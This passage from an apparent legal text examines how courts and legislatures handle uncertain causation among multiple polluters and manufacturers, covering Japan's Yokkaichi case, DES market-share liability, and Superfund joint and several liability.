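Air pollution posed a further difficulty, because the patients shared no employer or seller and their diseases were also common among people who had never lived near a factory. Around 1960, residents of Yokkaichi, a Japanese port with a large complex of refineries, chemical works and power plants, began suffering from asthma, bronchitis and emphysema. Nine patients sued six companies in 1967.

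The judges drew on earlier Japanese pollution cases, which Gresser (1975) describes in *The 1973 Japanese Law for the Compensation of Pollution-Related Health Damage*. Villagers downstream of a mine blamed cadmium in the water for itai-itai disease, which made their bones brittle and painful. The court asked whether the discharge had come before the disease, whether more exposure meant more disease, whether less polluted places had fewer cases, and whether clinical or experimental evidence contradicted the link. The villagers won in 1971, although malnutrition also appeared to have contributed to their illness. In a suit over mercury poisoning at Niigata the same year, a high statistical correlation and evidence of how the mercury had reached the victims shifted the burden of proof to the company.

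In July 1972 the Yokkaichi court ordered the six companies to pay 88.2 million yen, less than half of what the plaintiffs had claimed. It first considered whether the emissions as a whole had caused the illnesses. Pollution in the district was four times the level elsewhere, and winds carried sulphur oxides from the plants towards the patients' homes. Hospital records showed more lung disease in the polluted areas, and the studies took age, sex and smoking into account. The court accepted this as proof of causation, although no doctor could prove that a particular patient would have stayed healthy without the pollution.

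The plaintiffs still had to link the illnesses to each company. They relied on Article 719 of Japan's Civil Code, which makes people who commit a wrong together jointly and severally liable, even if nobody can establish which of them did the damage. At Yokkaichi, the Mitsubishi companies shared managers and shareholders and supplied one another's plants, so the court treated their emissions as one, including those of a company that had emitted very little. The other companies were liable because they should have foreseen the danger from the combined smoke. A patient therefore had to prove what the whole complex had done and how each company was connected to it. Any solvent company could have to pay the others' shares of the damages. The Supreme Court of Japan also applied Article 719 in a 2021 ruling on asbestos in building materials.

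Japanese courts did not formally lower the standard of proof. *Reevaluating the Role of the Tort Liability System in Japan* (2020) describes the standard as a "strong probability" that a reasonable person would not doubt, which sounds stricter than 51 percent. The Yokkaichi judges applied their standard mainly to causation in the group, then drew conclusions about individual patients from less evidence than a British court would have wanted. The weaker evidence about individuals matters least when pollution multiplies the rate of a disease several times. With a smaller increase, many people whom the pollution had not harmed would win their claims.

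Yoshida, Morio and Yokoyama report that sulphur dioxide fell greatly after limits on total emissions began in 1972. Yoshida was the medical professor whose epidemiology the court had used. The judgment came in the same year as the limits, so we cannot tell from the fall in pollution how much the judgment contributed. Gresser says fear of endless litigation persuaded Japanese business to look for an alternative, which became a compensation scheme funded by a levy on polluters.

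### The German presumption

Germany tried to make cause easier to prove through legislation. Its Environmental Liability Act of 1990 made the operators of listed industrial plants strictly liable for injuries and property damage caused by their emissions. It also created a *presumption of cause*, meaning that a court must assume the causal link unless the defendant rebuts it. To rely on this presumption, a claimant has to show that the plant was capable of causing the damage in the circumstances, given the substances released, the weather, and the time and place of the injury. The act gives victims a right to information from operators to help them show this.

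The presumption does not apply if the operator shows that the plant was running normally, with no breakdown and in compliance with its operating conditions, or that something else was also capable of causing the damage. The act therefore helps someone who becomes ill after a chemical leak much more than someone who has breathed lawful emissions for years. The Yokkaichi patients would probably have gained little from it, because their illnesses had other possible causes and much of the pollution came from plants in normal operation.

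German courts have seldom applied the presumption, and there are few published judgments on it. Some victims may have settled because of it, and settlements leave no public record, but its exceptions are a simpler explanation for its rare use. An operator with good records of its compliance can usually return the burden of proof to the victim.

### Paying for harm that someone else may have caused

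Easier proof makes some defendants pay for diseases they did not cause. Lord Bingham acknowledged this injustice in *Fairchild*, but he considered it worse to deny compensation to a worker whose employers had all broken a duty meant to protect him from that disease. He added that, under the old rule, an employer could make itself immune from mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom others had already exposed to too much asbestos.

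The strength of the objection depends on which defendants can still pay. Suppose four careless employers exposed the same 100 workers equally, all 100 died of mesothelioma, and each employer caused 25 of the deaths. Each employer is only 25 percent likely to have caused any given death, so under the ordinary test none is liable. If each pays a quarter of every loss, it pays the equivalent of 25 deaths, the number it caused. Joint and several liability gives the same result after contribution if all four are solvent. If three are insolvent, the fourth pays for all 100 deaths, four times as many as it caused. If the fourth were liable only for its share, the families would instead lose three quarters of their compensation.

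Parliament had a reasonable case for placing that loss on a careless employer and its insurers rather than on a widow. The case is weaker where most of the risk did not come from a wrongdoer. If 100 people had died in circumstances like Costello's, the employer would have caused about 15 of the deaths and paid for all 100. Keeping a proven wrongdoer from escaping liability is a good reason to make the employer pay something, but payment in proportion to the risk it created would also have achieved that.

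## The DES drug cases and payment by market share

The women who sued over diethylstilbestrol, or DES, had fallen ill because their mothers took the drug during pregnancy. Most had no way to find out which company had made the pills, whereas mesothelioma patients could usually name the employers that had exposed them to asbestos. The DES cases led courts to adopt *market-share liability*, under which each maker of an interchangeable product pays a share of the loss equal to its share of sales.

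### One formula and hundreds of makers

DES is a synthetic hormone that acts like oestrogen. *DES and the Identification Problem* (Roberts and Royster, 1983) reports that the British scientist E. C. Dodds first made it in 1937 on a public research grant and never patented it. It cost about a three-hundredth as much as natural oestrogen. In 1947 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began allowing companies to sell it to prevent miscarriages. The FDA required every company to use the same standard formula, and from 1952 new makers could enter the market without FDA approval. Estimates range from 151 to about 300 makers, and from 500,000 to six million pregnant women who took the drug.

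DES did not prevent miscarriages. According to Arizona State University's history of the litigation, William Dieckmann and colleagues at the University of Chicago showed in 1953 that it did not prevent complications of pregnancy, but doctors kept prescribing it. In the late 1960s Arthur Herbst, a Boston doctor, noticed a rare vaginal cancer in several teenage girls. Researchers linked the cancer to the DES their mothers had taken, and in 1971 the FDA acted to stop the drug's use in pregnancy. By 1983 doctors had reported about 250 cases of the cancer in exposed daughters. Many more daughters had abnormal growths that needed regular, painful checks.

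The cancer was so rare in young women that it was easier to link to DES than a common lung disease is to factory smoke. Plaintiffs had trouble identifying which company had made the pills. Pharmacists often filled a prescription with whichever company's DES they had in stock. By the time a daughter became ill, her mother had often forgotten what the pills looked like and the pharmacy no longer had the records.

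### Why the two hunters did not fit

California's courts had already dealt with an unidentified wrongdoer in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a companion, and shot from one of their guns struck his eye. He could not prove which hunter had hit him, and a 50 percent probability for each fell just short of the civil standard of proof. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so the court held both jointly and severally liable. This rule is called *alternative liability*.

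Judith Sindell, whose doctors had removed a malignant tumour from her bladder, sued eleven drug companies. The trial court dismissed her claim because she could not say which of them had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California revived the claim but refused to apply the *Summers* rule unchanged. Both hunters in *Summers* were defendants, so one of the defendants must have caused the injury. About 200 companies had made DES, and only five were still defendants on appeal, so the company that had harmed Sindell might not be among them.

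The drug companies also argued that alternative liability applies only if the defendants know more than the victim about what happened. The court disagreed, since the hunters had known no better than their companion whose shot hit him. Courts in New York and Wisconsin later agreed with the companies on this point.

Sindell argued next that the companies had acted together, because they had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The court replied that firms in most industries do this and that it did not amount to an agreement to skip tests or warnings. It also declined to follow a 1972 federal case about blasting caps that had injured 13 children. The judge in that case had been willing to hold almost the whole American blasting-cap industry responsible, but that industry had only six manufacturers, which had left some of their safety work to a trade association.

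### Sindell's conditions

The court voted four to three to modify the *Summers* rule. Justice Stanley Mosk used a company's share of sales, rather than the number of companies, to estimate the chance that it had made the pills. If five of 200 firms had sold 90 percent of the DES, there was a 90 percent chance that one of them had supplied Sindell's mother.

The rule applied only if the companies had all used an identical formula and the victim was not to blame for being unable to identify the maker. She had to sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. She still had to prove that DES had injured her and that the companies had acted wrongfully. Each company then had to pay its share of the damages unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

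Mosk did not say how large a share had to be to count as substantial, although a law review article he relied on had suggested 75 to 80 percent. In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons, Inc.* (1985), the same court decided that 10 percent was too little. Christine Murphy had sued only Squibb, which she described as the country's second-largest seller, and its 10 percent share left a 90 percent chance that another company had made the pills.

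Mosk thought negligent companies, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the loss. The companies had helped make proof impossible by selling a drug whose effects took years to appear, though they had not destroyed the evidence. He also relied on Traynor's insurance argument from *Escola*.

Justice Frank Richardson dissented because a company could now be liable even if it had probably not harmed the plaintiff. He thought this treated DES victims better than other injured people, who must sue the person who hurt them and get nothing if that person has no money. He also warned that companies within reach of California's courts would pay for companies that were not, and that companies would become reluctant to sell new drugs. He pointed out that at most 0.4 percent of the exposed daughters had developed vaginal cancer. If victims needed a new remedy, he wanted the legislature to create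 it.

Richardson was right that the rule makes companies pay women they did not harm. Mosk answered that a company's total payments would still come close to the harm its own pills had caused. That would be true only if no company had to pay another's share, and *Sindell* left open whether a company could be made to.

### Who bears the missing share

The court settled the question in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), which governed at least 69 DES cases in San Francisco. The court held unanimously that each company owed only its own share, so a victim could not recover the shares of companies that were bankrupt or that she had not sued. It reasoned that joint and several liability would make a company's payment depend on whether it had money rather than on how much DES it had sold.

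The judges also declined to hold drug companies strictly liable for a dangerous design. Victims had to prove that a company had failed to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. They could not use market shares to support a fraud claim, because fraud depends on what a particular company knew and said.

Suppose a woman has lost $1,000,000. She sues three companies with 40, 30 and 20 percent of the market, and the company with the other 10 percent has gone out of business. Under *Brown*, the three pay $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000, and she bears the remaining $100,000. If the 30 percent company is also bankrupt, she receives $600,000.

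The victims in *Brown* had proposed scaling up the shares of the companies in court so that a woman recovered her whole loss. The three companies would then pay about $444,000, $333,000 and $222,000. The court thought this fairer to the companies than joint liability but rejected it because each company would still pay for more harm than its own pills had caused.

### When the shares match the harm

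Suppose 1,000 women have each lost $1,000,000, and all the pills were equally dangerous. The company with 40 percent of the market made the pills that injured about 400 of them. If every woman knew who had made her mother's pills, the company would pay those 400 women in full, a total of $400 million. Under market-share liability, it pays $400,000 to each of the 1,000 women, which is also $400 million. It therefore has the same reason to test the drug, warn doctors or stop selling it as it would if the women could identify the maker.

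The absent company injured the other 100 women. If every woman could identify the company that made the drug, those 100 would receive nothing and the other 900 would recover in full. Under *Brown*, every woman instead recovers $100,000 less than her full damages. The total shortfall is the same, but every woman receives some compensation.

The match is less exact if some women can identify the maker. Suppose half of the 400 women injured by the largest company's pills still have the bottle. The company pays those 200 women $200 million. If it also pays 40 percent of the losses of the other 800, or $320 million, it pays $520 million in total, though its pills caused $400 million of harm.

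A larger error arises if the products are not equally dangerous. Suppose the company with 40 percent of the market had made pills with half the risk. Its pills would injure 200 women instead of 400, and the total would fall from 1,000 to 800. The company would have caused 25 percent of the harm, or $200 million, but it would pay 40 percent, or $320 million. The makers of the more dangerous pills would pay too little.

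This also weakens the incentive to make a product safer. Halving the risk prevented $200 million of harm but reduced the company's own payments by only $80 million. The company keeps 40 percent of the saving, and one with 5 percent of the market would keep only 5 percent. German employers who shared an accident insurance class had the same problem.

DES largely avoided this problem because every company had to use the same formula. A company could still reduce the harm by selling less, which would also reduce its share of the payments.

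### Other ways to divide the bill

Therese Collins, the plaintiff in *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1984), was 17 when surgeons removed her uterus and part of her vagina. At least 120 companies had sold pills of the size her mother took. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered California's rule fair but unworkable, because many companies had lost their records or closed, and each case would need a second trial just to establish market shares.

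The Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted a theory later known as *risk contribution*. A victim could recover all her damages from a single company if she proved that it had wrongfully made or sold the type of DES her mother took. That company could bring others into the case, and any of them could avoid liability by proving that its pills could not have reached the mother. A jury then divided the damages among the rest. It could consider market share, as well as whether a company had tested the drug, warned of its dangers, led the effort to win FDA approval or kept selling the drug after it should have known of the risk.

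A Wisconsin jury could therefore make a more careful company pay less than its market share. But every jury has to compare the conduct of many companies over many years, and two juries might divide the same blame differently. The court also accepted that some of the companies that paid might be innocent.

Washington's highest court, also in 1984, started by presuming that all the companies in a case had equal market shares. In the example, each of the three would owe a third. If the two smaller companies proved shares of 30 and 20 percent, and the largest could not prove its own, the largest would owe the remaining 50 percent. This rule gives companies a reason to produce their sales records, but it can overcharge a company whose records are missing through no fault of its own.

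New York's highest court could learn from these examples when it decided *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). Nearly 500 DES cases were pending in the state, and the legislature had given women one year to bring claims that had expired before they knew they were ill. California had spent years trying to calculate shares of local markets before it settled on national figures. New York used the national market from the start and, like California, made each company pay only its own share.

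Unlike the other states, New York did not let companies escape liability by proving that they had not made the pills a plaintiff's mother took. Suppose the 20 percent company sold only red pills and the mother remembers taking white ones. In California the company would pay nothing, but in New York it would still owe $200,000 if it had sold DES for use in pregnancy. Chief Judge Sol Wachtler reasoned that a company was liable for the risk it had created for the whole public, and that selling an easily recognised pill did not make it less culpable.

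Judge Mollen disagreed with this part of the decision. He would have released any company that could prove it hadn't made the pills a woman's mother took, and made the others jointly and severally liable so that the women would recover in full. Wachtler answered that a small company could then owe all of a woman's damages just because its pills looked like other companies' pills.

The New York rule does not depend on who caused a particular injury, and the court admitted that payments would not match the harm each company had done within the state. A company that had sold all its DES in Texas would still have to pay in New York. If every state had adopted the rule, such a company would have paid about the right amount nationally, but some states did not. The highest courts of Missouri and Iowa refused to hold companies liable when women could not identify the maker, and the Iowa court left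 any change to the state legislature.

### The Dutch choice

Six Dutch women with cancer sued ten companies over DES that their mothers had taken between 1953 and 1967. Two lower courts dismissed the claims because the women could not identify which company had made the DES their mothers took. The advocate general, an independent adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court, recommended market-share liability. In its *DES-arrest* (1992), the Supreme Court went further and held each company liable for the whole loss.

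The Dutch Supreme Court relied on an article of the Dutch Civil Code that resembles the rule for the two hunters. A woman had to show that the company had wrongfully sold DES in the relevant years, that at least one other company had done the same, and that DES had injured her but nobody could now tell which company had made it. She did not have to sue or even list every maker. A company could escape liability by proving that its own pills had not caused her illness.

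The Dutch Supreme Court, the Hoge Raad, gave two main reasons for rejecting payment by market share. Victims would bear the share of any maker that was bankrupt or untraceable, and they would have to sue as many companies as possible and then argue about each one's sales. A company that had paid in full could claim contribution from the others, but the court did not decide whether market shares should determine how much each owed.

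In the example, the woman could sue the 20 percent company alone and collect $1,000,000. If contribution were proportional to sales, that company would recover $400,000 and $300,000 from the two larger ones, and the three would have to cover the absent company's $100,000. If both larger companies were bankrupt, the 20 percent company would bear the whole $1,000,000.

The British Parliament made the same choice for mesothelioma in 2006, but it is harder on the DES companies. Each careless employer in the British cases had exposed the worker to asbestos, while there is an 80 percent chance that a company with a fifth of the DES market did not make the drug that a particular woman's mother took. In a commentary on the judgment, E. H. Hondius said it had struck Dutch lawyers like a bomb, but he thought the result fair. He expected it to have a limited effect, because few other products were generic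 drugs that any company could make.

### Why the rule rarely travelled

DES suited market-share liability unusually well. Every maker used the same formula, the disease was rare without the drug, and the date of the pregnancy showed which months of sales were relevant. The Hymowitz court stressed that DES was "a singular case".

Lead paint met few of these conditions. Paint in old houses poisons children who swallow flakes or dust, and usually nobody can tell who made the lead pigment. In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a boy named Steven Thomas use the *Collins* rule against the makers of white lead pigment. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, he had already settled with two landlords' insurers for about $325,000.

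The pigment makers argued that their products had differed considerably, and that paint companies had decided which pigment to use and how much. They pointed out that lead has many sources and causes no distinctive disease, so it could be uncertain whether paint had caused a child's injury at all. An old house might have layers of paint from different decades, making it hard to decide which year's sales should count. A dissenting justice noted that Wisconsin was now the only state to apply any form of collective liability in lead paint suits. Before the decision, a lawyer who had long argued for such rules told the ABA Journal that Wisconsin was "the last, best hope".

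Few victims could use the ruling. Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory* (2021) describes a dispute between the court and the state legislature that left a window for these suits only from 2005 to 2011. About 170 people sued under the theory, and three of the cases went to trial in 2019. In 2021 a federal appeals court reversed a $6 million verdict. Governments had meanwhile brought public nuisance suits over lead paint, and these did not require tracing the pigment in each house to its maker.

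Payment by market share suited petrol better. Refiners added a chemical called MTBE to make fuel burn more cleanly, and it leaked from storage tanks into drinking water. Fuel from different refiners mixes in pipelines and tanks, so nobody could trace the MTBE in a well to one company. New Hampshire sued the oil companies, and in 2013 a jury set the state's loss at about $816 million. It held ExxonMobil liable for its 29 percent share of the state's petrol market, or about $236 million, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the award in 2015. A refiner that used less MTBE per litre than its rivals would still overpay under this method, for the same reason as the maker of the safer pills.

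Asbestos products vary much more, because they contain different types and amounts of fibre and some release far more dust than others. A company's sales are therefore a poor measure of the harm it caused. The same is true of AI models that fail at different rates, which complicates proposals to apply the market-share rule to them. Unlike DES daughters, builders may have handled several companies' products, any of which could have added to their dose. In 2021, Japan's Supreme Court applied the joint-wrongdoing rule from the Yokkaichi case to claims over asbestos in building materials.

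## Hazardous waste and liability for the whole clean-up

Courts could use sales figures to estimate each DES company's share of the harm because every company sold the same pill. But factory waste varies, and once several firms' chemicals have mixed in the same ground, there may be no way to tell how much of the damage each firm did. American courts, and later Congress, therefore let the injured party collect the whole cost from any one of the firms.

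### Two pipelines and one lake

C. H. Landers drained and cleaned a small lake on his land in Texas and stocked it with fish. He claimed that a pipeline belonging to the East Texas Salt Water Disposal Company broke around 1 April 1949, and 10,000 to 15,000 barrels of salt water ran across his land into the lake. At about the same time, a pipeline from a Sun Oil well also broke, and oil and salt water flowed into a stream that fed the lake. The fish, worth at least $126.15, died.

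Under Texas law at the time, Landers could hold the two firms jointly liable only if they had acted together. Otherwise he had to sue each separately and prove its share of the damage, which was practically impossible. The Texas Supreme Court abandoned this rule in *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co* (1952). Justice Calvert wrote that earlier decisions seemed to rest on the view that it was better for a victim to lose everything than for any wrongdoer to pay for more than it had caused. The court defined an *indivisible injury* as one that nobody can apportion among the wrongdoers with reasonable certainty, and held each wrongdoer liable for the whole of such an injury. Landers could sue either firm or both, and a firm sued alone could bring the other into the case.

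The rule did not extend to the trees and grass that the disposal company's salt water had killed on its way to the lake, since Sun Oil had no part in that. The rule was easier to justify than the one for the two hunters in *Summers*, which could make a man pay even though his shot had hit nobody, because if Landers's account was right, both firms had helped to kill his fish. The court ruled before any trial, so Landers still had to prove that account.

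### The four classes of liable party

Congress applied the same idea to abandoned waste dumps in 1980. Chemicals had seeped out of Love Canal, a former industrial landfill in Niagara Falls, New York, and President Carter had ordered an evacuation. Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), usually called Superfund after the trust fund it set up with $1.6 billion from industry and the federal government. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can use this fund to clean up a site and then sue the responsible parties for the cost, or it can order them to do the work themselves.

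The act makes four classes of party liable:

- the current owner and operator of the site
- anyone who owned or operated it when the waste went into the ground
- anyone who arranged for the disposal or treatment of their waste there, typically the factory that produced it
- any transporter that chose the site and took the waste to it

Liability is strict, so a firm can owe money even if it followed every regulation of its day and held a government permit for the dumping. It is also retroactive and covers waste that firms disposed of before 1980, so a company could receive a bill in 1990 for something it did lawfully in 1960.

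The act covers the cost of the clean-up, damage to natural resources and some health studies. It does not compensate people the waste has made ill. They still have to bring an ordinary claim and prove what caused their disease.

### Why the defendants have to divide the harm

An early draft of the law said that liability would be "strict, joint and several". Congress deleted those words shortly before passing the law, and the defendants in *United States v. Chem-Dyne Corp* (1983) argued that the deletion ruled out joint and several liability. The government had sued 24 companies over a treatment site in Ohio that held about 608,000 pounds of material from 289 producers and transporters. The companies quoted a speech by Senator Jesse Helms, who had called joint and several liability grossly unfair to people who had contributed little or nothing to a leak.

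Judge Carl Rubin gave the speech little weight because Helms had opposed the bill. Its sponsors had instead explained the deletion as a way to avoid imposing one standard on every case, and they expected judges to follow the common law. Rubin therefore applied the common-law rule. Each party is liable for all of the harm unless there is a reasonable basis for dividing it, in which case each pays only for its own part. A company that wants to pay only a part has to prove that the harm can be divided.

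This was hard to prove at Chem-Dyne. Some of the wastes had mixed, and the parties disputed which ones had reached the groundwater. The companies also could not divide the harm by counting barrels, because a small amount of a very toxic chemical that moves easily through soil can do more damage than a large amount of a milder one. Rubin did not hold anyone liable for the whole cost, but he refused to rule it out before trial. The federal appeals courts adopted his approach. When companies argued in *O'Neil v. Picillo* (1989) that it was unfair, one of those courts repeated that a defendant had to show the harm was divisible.

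### Splitting a $10 million bill

Suppose a clean-up costs $10 million, four firms are responsible for 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the waste, and the two largest are bankrupt. Under several liability, the other two firms pay $1.5 million and $500,000, and the public pays the remaining $8 million.

Under joint and several liability, the government can collect the whole $10 million from either solvent firm, which can then claim contribution from the other. If the judge divides the cost in proportion to their waste, 15 to 5, the firms end up paying $7.5 million and $2.5 million, each five times its own share, and the public pays nothing. If the 15 percent firm also went bankrupt, the 5 percent firm would owe the full $10 million, or 20 times its share.

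In a contribution suit, the judge may divide the cost by whatever factors seem fair, and need not follow the quantities of waste. But the claim may come late, and until it is resolved a firm can carry the whole debt while it looks for the other liable parties. In a case over a dump near Columbia, South Carolina, described in a Justice Department brief, one disputed question was whether a court could postpone the waste producers' contribution claims to a separate proceeding.

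The EPA can offer quick settlements to firms that contributed very little, called *de minimis* parties. In the example, the 5 percent firm might pay $1 million early, which is twice its share but far less than the $2.5 million or $10 million it might otherwise owe. In return, the act protects it from contribution claims. The others' liability falls only by the amount the settling firm paid, so the 15 percent firm would now face $9 million instead of $7.5 million. Larger contributors often contest these deals for this reason.

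### When a court may divide the bill

In *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court made it easier for a company to show that a harm was divisible. Brown & Bryant, a distributor of farm chemicals, began working on 3.8 acres in Arvin, California, in 1960. In 1975 it expanded onto 0.9 adjoining acres owned by two railway companies. Pesticides spilled and soaked into the groundwater. By 1989 the distributor was insolvent, and by 1998 the federal and state governments had spent more than $8 million on the site. The governments sued the railways as owners of part of the land, and Shell as the supplier of some of the pesticides.

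Neither side gave the trial judge any help in dividing the cost, since the railways and Shell denied all responsibility and the governments wanted everything. The judge devised his own formula for the railways:

share of the land (19%) × share of the time (45%) × share of the contamination due to the chemicals that mattered on their land (two thirds) ≈ 6%

The trial judge raised his estimate of the railways' share by half to allow for errors, and held them liable for 9 percent of the clean-up cost. He assigned Shell 6 percent. The appeals court thought the data were too poor to divide the cost and made the railways and Shell liable for all of it. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one, accepting the 9 percent as a reasonable estimate although the records did not show exactly what had spilled where.

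Shell owed nothing, because the Court decided that a company "arranges" for disposal only if it intends some of its product to go to waste. Shell knew that its pesticide often spilled during deliveries, but it had given distributors safety manuals and discounts for better equipment. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because she thought Shell had done much more than know about the spills. It had insisted on delivery in bulk, which saved it money, and had specified the equipment for transferring the chemical.

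Nine percent of $8 million in spending is $720,000. With the distributor insolvent and Shell out of the case, the governments could not recover the rest from anyone. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009), a law firm's note to clients, called the decision a stark shift away from joint and several liability. Lawyers call the part of a bill that belongs to a missing or bankrupt party an *orphan share*. In the $10 million example, similarly rough evidence could cut the two solvent firms' combined bill from $10 million to $2 million and leave the public with an $8 million orphan share.

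Mugdan (2010), in *The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic*, argued that even if pollution had been uniform across the land and the years, multiplying the railways' share of the land by their share of the time would understate their part, because for the first 15 years the site consisted only of the distributor's own land. Adding up the acres year by year gives the railways nearly 10 percent, slightly more than the formula's 8.6 percent or so before its other adjustments. The judge had also found that the distributor's land released at least ten times as much pollution as the railways' land, which by itself implies a share of about 9 percent or less for the railways.

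The government's lawyers raised a more serious objection, arguing that the judge should have asked what the clean-up would have cost if the railways' land had been the only source of contamination. Removing a tenth of the contamination from groundwater may require nearly the same wells and pumps as removing all of it, so a firm's share of the waste can be a poor guide to the cost it caused.

### Parent companies and the Bestfoods ruling

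A company can also limit its exposure by putting a dirty plant in a subsidiary. CPC International had owned Ott, a chemical company that later went out of business and whose plant left polluted land behind. The trial court held CPC liable because it had chosen Ott's directors, put its own officials in Ott's senior jobs and helped shape Ott's environmental policy.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) describes the two ways a parent company can still be held liable after the decision. A court can *pierce the corporate veil*, which means ignoring the subsidiary's separate legal identity because its owner has misused it, usually for fraud. The parent can also be liable for its own acts if it operated the plant, meaning that it managed or directed work specifically related to pollution, such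 as waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules. A parent does not become an operator just by owning the subsidiary and controlling its board.

Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held parent companies liable merely because they could control a subsidiary, while others already applied a narrow test. *Bestfoods* therefore changed the law in some parts of the country and left it much the same elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure the effects of reducing a parent company's liability. They studied 6,953 parent companies, which had an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They compared plants in regions where the law changed with plants in other regions, including plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

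Over the following five years, plants in the affected regions released 5 to 9 percent more toxic material into the ground, including in landfills. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the plants were making the same amount with less care. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, as Shavell's account of judgment-proof firms predicts. In the formula from the first section, the ruling had reduced A, the assets at risk, from those of the whole group to those of one subsidiary.

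This is better evidence than most on whether liability changes behaviour, because the comparison has a clear cause and date and rules out many other explanations. However, it measures pounds of waste, which may do little harm in a well-run landfill, and it relies on figures that the plants report to the EPA themselves. Akey and Appel mention other research with consistent results, including a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin that associated strict liability with fewer environmental accidents. But a 1990 paper by Ringleb and Wiggins argued that the risk of very large claims encourages companies to separate off their dangerous work, leaving it with firms that cannot pay.

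### How much went to lawyers

Critics said that Superfund produced more litigation than cleanup. The research institute RAND tested this in several studies. The first, *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992) by Acton, Dixon and colleagues, examined four insurers and five industrial firms with annual revenues above $20 billion. Between 1986 and 1989, the insurers spent 88 percent of their Superfund outlays on *transaction costs*, the cost of disputes over who should pay. The share was 69 percent for claims they had closed. The industrial firms spent only 19 percent of their outlays on transaction costs.

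*Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites* (Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt, 1993) used the spending of 108 firms from 1981 to 1991 to estimate that transaction costs took 32 percent of all private spending at the sites. With so few sites, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 20 and 44 percent. The share was higher for smaller firms, averaging 60 percent among those with revenues below $100 million. This was mainly because they had usually contributed less waste, and legal fees are much the same whether a firm owes $50,000 or $5 million.

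The share also varied with the stage of the clean-up, from 51 percent before the first detailed study of a site began to 20 percent once the main clean-up work was under way. In *Fixing Superfund*, Dixon (1994) combined the results for firms and insurers and put transaction costs at 36 percent of the roughly $11.3 billion that the private sector had spent through 1991. He expected the final figure to be between 23 and 31 percent.

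GAO's *Legal Expenses for Cleanup-Related Activities of Major U.S. Corporations* (1994) reached similar figures by a different method. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent questionnaires to 1,000 of the largest American corporations. Of the 666 that replied, 367 had been involved at Superfund sites. The median company spent a third of its Superfund money on legal costs. Companies that had never been more than de minimis parties spent 46 percent, while those with a major role at three or more sites spent 28 percent. Seventy-one percent of the 367 had been in lawsuits with other companies over contribution. The companies reported these figures themselves, and those that wanted Congress to change the law had some reason to report high legal costs.

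The private sector spent 36 percent of its money on disputes, or about 56 cents for every dollar it spent on investigating and cleaning up sites. That is a lot, but less than the estimates Shavell cites for ordinary accident claims. The comparison somewhat understates Superfund's dispute costs because it leaves out what the EPA and other public bodies spent on enforcement. However, responsible parties started 79 percent of the new clean-ups in fiscal year 1993, which the government would otherwise have had to finance. Litigation may have delayed the work. Only 80 of 1,275 listed sites were complete by the end of 1991, but the RAND researchers knew of no study that measured how much of the delay was due to disputes over liability.

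### Buying contaminated land

Because current owners are liable, a company that buys an old factory site may have to pay for its clean-up. Many experts on commercial property expected this to push new building onto farmland at the edge of cities. If both sides know that a clean-up will cost $2 million, the buyer can pay $2 million less and the sale can still go ahead. But if nobody knows what is in the ground, a buyer might refuse at any realistic price, and an owner might leave the land empty rather than have it tested.

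*The Impact of Environmental Liability on Industrial Real Estate Development*, in the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, gives reasons to doubt that Superfund was the main thing keeping developers out of old industrial districts. High taxes and congestion also deterred them, and the liability might add relatively little. These effects are hard to separate because the most contaminated sites are often in places where few people want to build anyway.

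From 1989 the EPA occasionally promised individual buyers of contaminated land that it would not sue them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Innocent Landowners" and "Prospective Purchasers" Under the Superfund Act* (2003), Congress wanted a method that took less work, and in 2002 it exempted from liability buyers who investigate the land properly beforehand and do not obstruct the clean-up. The change removes a deterrent to reusing the land, while the companies that put the waste there remain liable.

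### Old waste and vanished polluters

Joint and several liability helps only where another responsible party can pay, so bankruptcy remains a serious problem for the programme. By 2020, the EPA had brought claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim, according to Akey and Appel.

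The trust fund is supposed to cover the remaining sites. Taxes on oil and chemicals supplied much of its money until they lapsed at the end of 1995. The fund then depended increasingly on general taxation until Congress restored those taxes in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 the EPA added PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting chemicals once common in non-stick and stain-resistant products, to the list of covered substances. It said at the time that it did not intend to pursue farmers or public water utilities that had only received the chemicals. That same year, Vermont and New York used the Superfund approach in laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage.

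Helms's objection applies most strongly to companies that broke no rule and contributed little waste. They could not have known in 1960 what standard Congress would set in 1980, and they may now pay for the waste of companies that no longer exist. Congress accepted part of this argument in 2002, when it exempted some firms that had sent only very small quantities. The Congressional Budget Office analysed proposals to end liability for lawful disposal before 1981 or 1987, but the law still imposes retroactive liability.

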